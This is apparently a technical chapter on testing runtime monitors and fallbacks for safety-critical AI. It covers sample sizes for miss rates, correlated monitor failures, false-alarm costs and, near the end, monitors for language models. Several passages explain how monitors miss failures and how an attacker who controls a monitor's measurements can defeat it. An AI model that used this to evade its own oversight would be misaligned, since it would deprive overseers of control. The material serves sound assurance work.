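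The list of harmful failures also needs updating, because the new model makes different mistakes. Suppose the old reader misread 100 signs in the fog test and the gate caught 90 of them. The new reader misreads only 60, but the gate catches 45. Although the new reader makes fewer mistakes, the gate's miss rate has risen from 10% to 25% and the number of undetected misreadings from 10 to 15.

Running both versions on the same images shows which failures are new. If the 15 undetected misreadings include signs that the old system read correctly or flagged, the team can examine those images before deciding whether to install the update. The team can reuse its held-out families as long as it uses the results only to accept or reject the new version, not to change the recipe or the detector.

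## How many test cases a claimed miss rate needs

A result such as 45 misreadings caught out of 60 describes one test. The hazard budget needs a limit on the miss rate for all the cases the gate will meet in use, and even a perfect test score leaves that rate uncertain. If a gate misses a share p of target cases and the test cases are independent, it catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a miss rate below p with 95% confidence, the team needs so many cases that a gate with a miss rate of p would pass at most 5% of the time:

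(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a claimed miss rate of 1%, the smallest n is 299, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is 0.0495. When p is small, n is about 3/p. The 59 training runs in the previous section come from the same formula with p = 5%.

### Allowing for a miss

If the test plan allows one miss, the chance of getting either no miss or one has to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
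|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The team has to choose a column before it starts testing. Suppose it tests 299 cases, finds one miss and then adds 174 cases to reach the 473 in the next column. A gate that misses exactly 1% can then pass with either no misses in the first 299 cases or one miss in all 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

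A test that allows no misses also rejects many gates that meet the limit. A gate that misses 0.5% of target cases, half the limit, passes the 299-case test only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a gate would need a miss rate of about 0.035%. Allowing two misses in 628 cases raises the 0.5% gate's chance of passing to 39%, so a larger test is worthwhile if the team expects the gate's miss rate to be near the limit.

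Only target cases count towards n. In the hazard budget, these are the model's harmful failures, because an image that the model reads correctly contains no information about misses. To collect 299 failures, the team needs about 1,000 foggy images if the sign reader fails on 30% of them, or about 15,000 clean images if it fails on 2%. To support the strictest limit in the invented budget, a miss rate of about 2%, the detector must catch all 149 harmful failures in a test. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* missed 2 of 31 failures, so the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 19%.

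### Correlated cases count for less

All these numbers assume independent cases. Suppose a gate correctly rejected all 2,212 runway images that Dario and colleagues used for testing. If the images were independent, the miss rate would be below 0.14% with 95% confidence. But they show only 79 runways, with an average of 28 images each, and a gate that fails on one image of a runway is likely to fail on others of the same runway. If each runway counts as one case, the upper limit rises to 3.7%.

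Survey statisticians use a formula for the cases in between. With k images per runway and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two images of the same runway, n images are worth roughly

n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation within a runway | Effective number of cases | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,212 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 598 | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 153 | 1.9% |
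| 1 | 79 | 3.7% |

Even a weak correlation more than triples the limit. A test without misses can't show which row applies, because every outcome is the same. Counting each runway once gives a limit that holds whatever the correlation within a runway.

Altered copies of an image add less evidence than their number suggests. Dario and colleagues made 15 corrupted versions of each image, or 33,180 in all. Treating these as independent would give an upper limit of 0.009% on the miss rate, but they still show only 79 runways. Even the runway may be too small a unit, and a careful team would count airports instead, because two or three parallel runways can appear in one picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* reports that about 64% of the samples in the second version of the image collection, presented in *LARD 2.0* (2026), come from airports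 with parallel runways.

Video frames are correlated in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure follows a failure with probability λ. For a gate that misses a share p of cases overall, the chance of catching n cases in a row is

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ) · p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

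With p at 1% and λ at 0.9, misses come in runs of ten on average, so the team needs about 2,950 consecutive frames instead of 299. If λ is 1, the outcome never changes during a test, so a gate with a 1% miss rate has a 99% chance of a perfect score no matter how many frames the team adds.

Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference for cases where an assessor suspects correlation but isn't sure of it. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can justify, and the method computes the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In their example, an assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests of a nuclear plant's protection system. As tests without failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or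 that the checks missed failures. This is a worst case, and an assessor who can rule out such problems would keep gaining confidence.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Some proposals aim for much lower rates. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to fix an acceptable failure probability, which the developer then has to verify by sampling. Their example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, at 99% confidence. To bound the failure rate they use Hoeffding's inequality, which for n cases without a miss gives an upper limit of

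√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%.

| Claimed miss rate, at 95% confidence | Exact formula | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 150 million |

To make a claim ten times stricter, a team needs ten times as many cases with the exact formula and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how little the results vary when misses are rare. Levy and Perl call such bounds "notoriously conservative" and accept that developers might abandon systems that are safe enough. Their method averages estimated probabilities, so they can't use the exact formula, which applies only to cases that either pass or fail. Testers of a gate can use it because a gate either catches a failure or misses it.

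Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance. If the limit of one in a billion applied to each test case, Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases without a failure, and the exact formula would require 4.6 billion. At a thousand images a second, testing would take 73 million years under Hoeffding's inequality and 53 days under the exact formula. Levy and Perl's certificate excludes OOD inputs and relies on a runtime monitor to flag them, so it can't establish that monitor's miss rate.

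Testing a control system takes far longer than fifty-three days when the limit is per hour, because the system makes many decisions in an hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At ten inputs a second, the software is allowed to fail on about 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 10¹⁵ independent inputs without a failure, or 34,000 years of testing a thousand inputs a second.

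Running the finished system in real time is worse. Butler and Finelli calculate that the first failure would take 10 billion hours to appear on average, which is 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system rarely receives inputs. At 0.1 seconds per test, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing. They add that systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, which removes much of the advantage.

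Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Other evidence gives limited help. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, the same reasoning gives it an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding on the next, or 92% after ten successes. Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect no "dramatic improvement".

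*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also reject the fixed limits that others had read into their first paper, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What a team can show depends on the system and on how much evidence the team can gather.

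Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of cases needed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to monitors in self-driving cars. In their formula for tests without failure, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the miss rate is practically zero needs about 750 cases, rather than 2,995, to become 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which is hard to justify for a gate against unfamiliar conditions because earlier successes on other shifts are weak evidence about a new one.

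The sign reader's budget is much easier to test. It allows one undetected harmful misreading per 100 hours, so about 300 hours of representative driving without one would give 95% confidence that the sign reader meets it. The difficulty is making the driving representative, because 300 hours may include no snow.

### When the test data do not match the road

A sample-size formula puts an upper bound on the miss rate only for the kind of cases tested. *LARD 2.0* criticises the first version of the runway collection because its way of choosing camera positions produces unrealistic landing scenarios. A perfect score on those images would not bound the miss rate on real approaches. Fog added by software has the same problem, since real fog may change the image in ways the software leaves out. The team can still use simulation to choose the fog density at which to collect real images.

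The proportions of the different kinds of shift also matter. A team that tests each kind separately can weight the results by how often each occurs. In the invented example below, the gate caught every failure in the test. The limits for the three tested shifts use 98.3% confidence each, so that all three hold together with at least 95% confidence.

| Shift | Share of harmful failures in use | Failures tested | Upper limit on misses | Weighted contribution |
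|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70% | 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.29% |
| Dirt | 23% | 300 | 1.36% | 0.31% |
| Snow | 5% | 50 | 7.9% | 0.39% |
| Anything untested | 2% | 0 | 100% | 2.00% |
| All | 100% | 1,350 | | 3.0% |

Treating the 1,350 cases as one random sample would give a limit of 0.22%, about a thirteenth of the weighted total. Two thirds of the weighted total comes from shifts with no examples. Running ten times as many tests of fog, dirt and snow would lower the total only to 2.1%, so the team would gain more by finding examples of the untested shifts or by keeping the car away from them. The 2% for untested shifts is a guess, and the team can't defend the total without justifying that guess.

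Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build this kind of weighting into a method for field data. They divide the operational design domain into situations such as "rain, low wind, night", and keep a separate failure estimate for each. For a yes-or-no outcome, the uncertainty of each estimate is usually 2/(n + 2) after n observations. A situation without data therefore has an uncertainty of 1, however good the record is elsewhere. When they applied the method to an object detector for road scenes, they found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden.

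Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is made in dense fog, and the gate lets a harmful failure through on 10% of those decisions and no others. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random decisions would probably contain no failures. If half of the 1,000 test decisions are in dense fog, about 50 failures get through. Each counts as 0.002 of a failure, because dense fog is 500 times as common in the test as on the road, and 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

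If dense fog is twice as common as the team assumed, the true rate is twice the estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or detailed data. Importance sampling also can't find a shift that the simulator never produces, so the last row of the table still applies.

### Why misses are hard to observe in service

Once the gate is in use, the log records its misses as ordinary readings, for example when the sign reader takes a 60 for an 80 and the gate raises no alarm. Accidents reveal very few of these misses. At the rates in the invented budget, the cars would drive about 280,000 hours and make 10,000 undetected harmful misreadings for each injury that drew attention to the problem.

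The misses are among the inputs that the gate accepted, so checking the alarms won't find them. Someone has to label a random sample of all decisions, including those that raised no alarm. To show that the car meets its budget of 17 undetected harmful misreadings per million decisions, the makers would need about 176,000 labelled decisions with no such misreading. This is practical for road signs, which a person can read from a stored image in seconds. But the sample has to cover many roads and drives, for the same reason that the landing test had to cover many runways.

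Sampling decisions this way measures the rate of undetected failures directly, without separate estimates of how common OOD inputs are and how many the detector misses. To learn the miss rate, the makers also have to count the failures that the gate caught, which is harder for a monitor that checks driving. Recordings show whether a manoeuvre was safe when the monitor let it continue, but Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on how they model other road users.

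Shadow mode avoids this problem. The gate runs in the car and records when it would have raised an alarm, but does not affect the driving, so the recordings show what happens without it. Because the gate does not protect the car during the trial, the car needs another safeguard, such as an attentive driver.

The records should distinguish misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many further successes an assessor needs to regain 95% confidence in a monitor after one failure. In one case, the monitor had about 900 billion successes before the failure, and an assessor who separated the two kinds of error needed about 10 trillion more. An assessor who only counted failures needed about a thousandth of that, and so would have regained confidence far too early. The distinction made no difference before a failure occurred.

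Field evidence also loses value when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much a record from one season is worth in another in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least as safe in spring and summer as in autumn and winter, because adverse scenarios are less common. 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. The method requires that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old, so it gives no credit for a gate's summer record when the gate is first used in snow.

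## Designing the fallback and combining monitors

A correct alarm protects the car only if a safe action still exists and there is time to take it. The hazard budget assumed that the fallback prevents every failure the detector flags. Suppose instead that the detector misses a share m of harmful failures, a share l of its alarms come too late, and the fallback fails in a share u of the remaining cases. The share of failures that nothing stops is then

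1 − (1 − m)(1 − l)(1 − u)

In the invented case, the detector missed 20% of the 300 harmful failures per million decisions, or 60. If a fifth of the alarms also come too late and the fallback fails one time in 20, the number of failures that get through rises to about 118.

### The time available

The point of no return is the last moment at which the fallback can start and still prevent the harm. Detection and decision both have to finish before then. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h when it misreads a 60 sign 200 metres before the roadworks. Braking at 3 m/s² to 60 km/h takes about 139 metres, so the car has to start braking within 61 metres, or 1.8 seconds. The fallback in the sign reader's requirement slows the car before asking the driver to confirm the limit, because waiting for a driver who took three seconds to answer would delay braking until it was too late.

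A monitor that judges each image separately can raise an alarm at once. Other monitors pool evidence over several frames to reduce false alarms, which takes time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a standard statistical result to this trade-off. The expected delay in detecting a change grows in proportion to

log(1/α) / I

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and I measures how much evidence of the change each new observation adds. Suppose the camera delivers 10 frames a second and dense fog has an I of 0.5 per frame. Tightening α from 5% to 0.1% raises the delay from about 6 frames to about 14, or 1.4 seconds, which the car can just afford. Light fog with an I of 0.05 would take about 14 seconds to detect at the stricter limit. By then the car would be well into the roadworks.

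Sometimes there is too little time for a human to help. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a controller for a lunar rover. One of its safety rules requires the predicted time to collision to stay above 2 seconds. A signal to Earth and back takes at least 2.5 seconds, so an operator's answer could arrive after the collision. The monitor and the fallback logic therefore run on board, within a control cycle of 2 milliseconds. They take 0.35 milliseconds in a typical cycle and at most 0.48 milliseconds in 99% of cycles. A time budget should use the slower figure, or a worst-case figure if one is available, because slow cycles are the most likely to miss deadlines.

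A fallback can achieve little if the alarm comes late. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated cars whose route planner gave faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area, and tested each monitor on 108 drives. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks per drive. The cars still completed only 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor, because the alarm often came too late to save the mission.

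Another monitor predicted where each command would lead and rejected bad commands before the car carried them out. It detected 59% of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%, with about five fallbacks per drive. Prediction helped only because this monitor also checked the mission's rules. A monitor that predicted collisions and other immediate driving dangers detected none of the faults.

### Keeping a safe action within reach

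*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design for switching to a fallback. The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that decides which is in charge. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, but they don't have to verify the learned controller fully. Instead, they limit its authority to times when the assumptions behind it hold, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

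This arrangement fails if the safe controller takes over too late to keep the system safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that uses a camera to avoid obstacles. If its vision network fails, the drone can land, but landing on a busy road creates a new hazard. The paper therefore defines a recovery set of states in which the drone stays safe without the network, such as standing still in a field. At every step, the controller plans one path towards the goal and another into the recovery set, and both paths must begin with the same move. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the drone already has a safe plan to follow.

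In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a path to a landing place on the far side. A comparison drone, which looked for a landing path only after its vision had failed, crash-landed on the road. The first drone had a perfect monitor, so this experiment tested only the fallback.

The fallback plan may use only measurements that stay accurate when the network fails. The simulated drone could still sense its speed and orientation, but not its position. For the same reason, a second reading by the same network is a poor fallback for the sign reader. It is better for the car to assume the lowest speed limit used in roadworks, because it can do that without reading anything.

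For an imperfect monitor, Sinha and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe throughout a run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

Here δ is the tolerated miss rate, n is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed, and D measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration. The method records the OOD score when each failure begins and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all the failures. With 99 recorded failures, a δ of 5% and no difference between calibration and use, at most 6% of runs become unsafe. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector triggers the fallback much more often.

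D is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the team collects its calibration runs with the same controller, using the true position to trigger the fallback. As with conformal risk control, nobody can usefully bound D for an unforeseen shift, so the method suits only places or seasons in which the team can make trial runs first.

The team also needs a rule for leaving the fallback, or the system may switch back and forth. Kaczmarek's rover stays in its safe state for at least 2 seconds or until it meets set stability conditions.

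### Trying different actions from the same moment

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a robot could still do anything useful after an alarm. It used two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The models failed 262 of 1,562 attempts at simulated tasks. The simulator saved the complete state of the robot and its model every 8 or 10 steps.

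The researchers then restored saved states and tried two actions from each. The robot either continued as before or followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, put down anything it was holding, drew back and resumed the task. They repeated each action several times with small random changes to the arm's movements, which gave 128,340 branches in all. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states, and every replay reproduced the recorded movement exactly.

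A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success in the remaining time was at least 50%. Each attempt had a limit of 220 steps. On the harder versions of the tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times.

| Action | Failures with a recoverable state | Median step of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | 44 |
| Recovery script | 33 of 66 | 64 |
| Whichever works better | 34 of 66 | 64 |

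The same alarm at step 60 could therefore be useful with one fallback and useless with another. Continuing was sometimes better than using the script. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable state if the robot continued, compared with 41 if it used the script.

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. On the 66 failures, its alarms came at step 133 on average, long after the typical last chance to recover. With OpenVLA-OFT, alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so late alarms alone don't prove that a monitor is worse than chance.

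### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a hopeless attempt can still save time. Under stop-and-reset, the robot abandons the attempt and starts again from a fresh scene. A false alarm then wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which the savings and losses are equal:

f* = p · d · c · (T − t) / ((1 − p) · (1 − c · (S − a) + C))

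The table explains each term and gives its value for the no-progress monitor on OpenVLA-OFT. Costs are measured in resets.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failures that raise an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t | Average time of a correct alarm | Step 133 |
| S | Length that the interrupted successes would have had | 116 steps |
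| a | Average time of a false alarm | Step 62 |
| C | Average cost of completing a task if nobody intervenes | 0.297 |

The value of c is a choice. It makes a typical successful attempt cost a tenth of a reset.

The numerator is the gain from correct alarms. Each one saves the 87 steps left before the time limit, which are worth 0.09 resets. It doesn't save a reset, because a failed attempt needs one anyway.

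The bottom is the loss from false alarms. Each false alarm adds a reset and the steps needed to complete the task from the start, but saves the 54 steps left in the interrupted attempt. The net loss is equivalent to 1.24 resets, so one false alarm cancels the gain from about 14 correct alarms.

The monitor would break even if it interrupted 1.01% of the attempts that would have succeeded, but it interrupted 7.25% of them. In 1,000 attempts, it would correctly stop about 121 failures, saving 11 resets, and raise about 63 false alarms, losing 78 resets.

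An ideal detector would flag every failure at the first step and save all 220 steps, equivalent to 0.23 resets. Even then, false alarms would outweigh the savings if their rate exceeded 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT or 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. The usual target of 5% is too high for both.

Real monitors may also exceed their target false-alarm rate. Researchers trained one to predict failure from OpenVLA-OFT's internal features and set its threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data. On held-out tasks, it interrupted 26.5% of successful attempts, averaged over three seeds.

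On the harder tasks, no monitor clearly did better than leaving the robot alone, even though standard measures of accuracy and timing mostly favoured the monitors. One reason for this mismatch is that every failure in the data ran to the time limit, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers scored only an early part of each attempt, the no-progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

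Changing the fallback helped more than changing the monitor. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the monitors' overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, though not enough to show a clear saving. Monitors did better where failures were common. In one weakened condition with a 34% failure rate, the feature-based monitor saved 0.04 resets per completed task.

These results assume that a failure wastes time but breaks nothing. Suppose each failure also causes damage equivalent to L resets unless an alarm stops it first. If L is added to the gain from a correct alarm and to the loss from failures in later attempts, the no-progress monitor breaks even when L is about 0.6. Even this monitor would therefore be worth using if a failure caused damage equivalent to more than one reset, provided its alarms came before the damage. In the invented driving case, preventing one crash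 could justify hundreds of needless fallbacks.

The experiments also covered only two models, ten basic tasks and one simple recovery script, all in simulation. A team can reuse the formula, but it needs to supply its own costs and measure the false-alarm rate on new data.

### When many alarms arrive together

*RESCUE* assigns the same cost to every reset, however many robots need one. But a fallback that relies on people slows down as alarms accumulate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the sign reader's gate raises 30 false alarms an hour in each car. If a person needed 30 seconds to review each alarm, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need 250 people working without a break.

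Dangerous surges can occur even when the average rate is low, because a single shift can affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests. The backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

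*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, returned them to depots in waves, and later began updating the fleet's software to give the cars more context about regional outages.

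A confirmation request may not come from an OOD detector, but a gate with a human fallback can fail in the same way, when requests arrive faster than reviewers can answer them. Suppose ten reviewers each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every two hours, about eight arrive per minute, which the reviewers can handle. If a power cut makes 600 cars send a request within five minutes, the reviewers answer 100 in that time, and the last car waits another 25 minutes.

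The operator should therefore plan for the largest credible surge, not the average, and rehearse it. The cars also need a safe action for when no answer arrives in time, and stopping may not be enough. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that stalled Waymos caused gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

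### Two monitors that miss the same cases

Adding a second monitor is an obvious way to reduce misses. If the gate raises an alarm whenever either monitor does, it misses only the failures that both miss. For two monitors that each miss a share m, with a correlation ρ between their misses, that share is

m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
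| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Misses are correlated whenever the same conditions are hard for both monitors. Suppose each monitor misses 2% of failures in clear weather and 50% in fog, and fog accounts for a sixth of all failures. Each monitor then misses 10% of all failures. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same 25% of failures in fog and the same 4.2% of all failures.

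To measure the dependence, testers need to run both monitors on the same harmful failures and count the four possible outcomes. The table shows an invented test with 400 failures.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 342 | 18 |
| **A misses** | 18 | 22 |

Each monitor misses 40 of the 400 failures, or 10%. If their misses were independent, about 4 failures would be missed by both. In fact, both miss the same 22, or 5.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The team should use the 5.5% in its hazard budget, with an upper confidence limit of just under 8%, and repeat the count for each family of shifts.

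If each of two monitors catches all of 299 failures, the team can claim a miss rate below 1% for each, but it can't multiply those rates to claim a miss rate below 0.01% for the pair. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 failures.

The second monitor also adds false alarms, so a fair test compares the pair with the better monitor alone, set to the pair's combined false-alarm rate. For the three runway monitors described earlier, most of the combined gain came from the number of images they rejected. The team can also match the response to the evidence. For example, the car might slow down if either monitor raises an alarm and pull over only if both do.

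To reduce the dependence, the team has to find what the monitors share.

| Shared part | How both can fail together | More independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| The sign reader's features | An unknown sign produces the features of a known one | A check that uses the map or the raw image |
| Camera | Dirt on the lens hides part of the sign | Another camera or another kind of sensor |
| Calibration data | Neither threshold takes account of snow | Data from other roads and seasons |
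| Computer | A crash stops the sign reader and its gate | A separate processor that treats silence as an alarm |

A detector that uses the sign reader's own features is especially likely to fail when the sign reader does, because a score computed from those features can't separate signs whose features match, as with the dogs and cats earlier. A separate network may keep information that the sign reader discarded, but it still depends on what the camera captures.

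*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a strict version of this limit for mobile networks. If an attacker controls enough of a network's measurements, they can be identical in a safe state and a dangerous one. Any monitor that reads only those measurements must then either miss the danger or interrupt safe operation, and combining several such monitors can't help. In one test network, trusting three counters that the attacker could not influence raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Adding an independent source of information can therefore help more than adding another detector on the same data.

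### Kaczmarek's bound for an imperfect monitor

A safety case needs an upper bound on the risk of the whole system, including the monitor's errors. Al-Eryani credits Kaczmarek with the strongest existing result of this kind for runtime assurance, which pairs an untrusted controller with a monitor and a verified fallback. Kaczmarek (2026) models the monitor as a sensor that makes random errors, and uses its measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of detection delays to bound the probability of failure over a fixed period. The bound needs the full distribution of delays because an average doesn't show how many alarms come too late for the fallback to prevent failure.

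*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives a related bound with simpler arithmetic. Its monitor decides which actions the controller may take. Over T decisions, the probability of breaking the safety requirement is at most

η + α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T

where η is the chance that the safety argument made at design time fails, and each α is a limit on the chance that the monitor permits an unsafe action at that step. If the sign reader makes 600 decisions an hour and each α is 17 in a million, the bound is about 1% for one hour, plus η. After about 98 hours the sum exceeds 1 and the bound says nothing, so the period has to be short.

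Adding the chances in this way doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent. The bound also holds whatever the controller proposes, even if an attacker replaces the controller. But each α must be valid at its own step, given everything that has happened so far. For example, an error rate that averages 17 in a million over a year of driving may be higher in fog, so the average doesn't justify using that value for α there.

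Kaczmarek's bound likewise assumes that the monitor's errors are random and that testers can measure their rates. Testers can't measure the error rate for a sign that nobody has photographed. Al-Eryani objects that attacks have no such rate, because an attacker can choose the cases in which the monitor fails.

The makers can therefore use such a bound only for shifts they have tested. They should calculate it from upper confidence limits for the miss rate and the share of late alarms, and from the measured failure rate of the fallback. For untested shifts and attacks, they should assume that the monitor does not reduce the risk.

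## Applying the same tests to language models

The makers of a sign reader can look through the photographs they trained it on. A large language model learns from a vast mix of text, much of it from the web, and its developer often keeps the details secret. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad training data have blurred the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs. For example, a question about medieval tax law is unlike what a bank's chatbot usually receives, but the model may have learned from thousands of pages on the subject. A team therefore has to choose a reference other than the training data to define what counts as in-distribution before it can set a threshold or count misses.

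### Three usable references

| Reference | What an alarm means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product's normal traffic | The request is unlike those the product usually receives | A fraudulent request worded like an ordinary one |
| The examples used to train a safety classifier | The text resembles examples labelled harmful | A kind of harm, a language or a format missing from the examples |
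| The model's activations on approved tasks | The model is processing the input in an unusual way | A wrong answer that comes from the usual processing |

Normal traffic can mean single requests or whole runs of an agent, a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The team can collect this traffic without knowing the training data, but it has to remove harmful requests and update the collection as customers' habits change.

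The second reference belongs to a classifier for known harms, not to an OOD detector. The classifier's measured error rates are likely to hold for requests similar to its training data. A request in a language missing from that data is OOD for the classifier, even if the language model can handle it.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and they play the same role as the sign reader's features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts with a "trusted set" of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, then checks whether a new output comes from the same internal mechanisms. The team chooses the trusted set, so the method also works without the training data.

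### Calibrating an alarm on text as it appears

Schirmer and colleagues monitor an answer while a model is writing it. At each step, a signal estimates how likely the answer is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time it falls below a threshold. A safe answer causes a false alarm only if its lowest signal value is below the threshold, so the usual conformal calibration can use that one value per answer, however many steps the answer has.

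The tests used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and two collections of harmful exchanges. In the mathematics test, a wrong answer counted as "unsafe". Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%.

| Test | Source of the signal | Unsafe answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | A model trained to grade each step | Over 90% at a limit of about 30% false alarms |
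| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | Mistral's own confidence in each word | About 50% at the same limit |
| Harmful single answers | A classifier trained on that collection | Close to 100% |
| Harmful conversations | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Below 80% |

The calibrated thresholds kept false alarms within their limits, but the share of unsafe answers caught (the power) depended on the signal. With Llama Guard, the monitor missed more than a fifth of harmful conversations. Schirmer and colleagues can calibrate the threshold to limit misses instead. This worked in the mathematics test, but strict limits on misses led to many false alarms.

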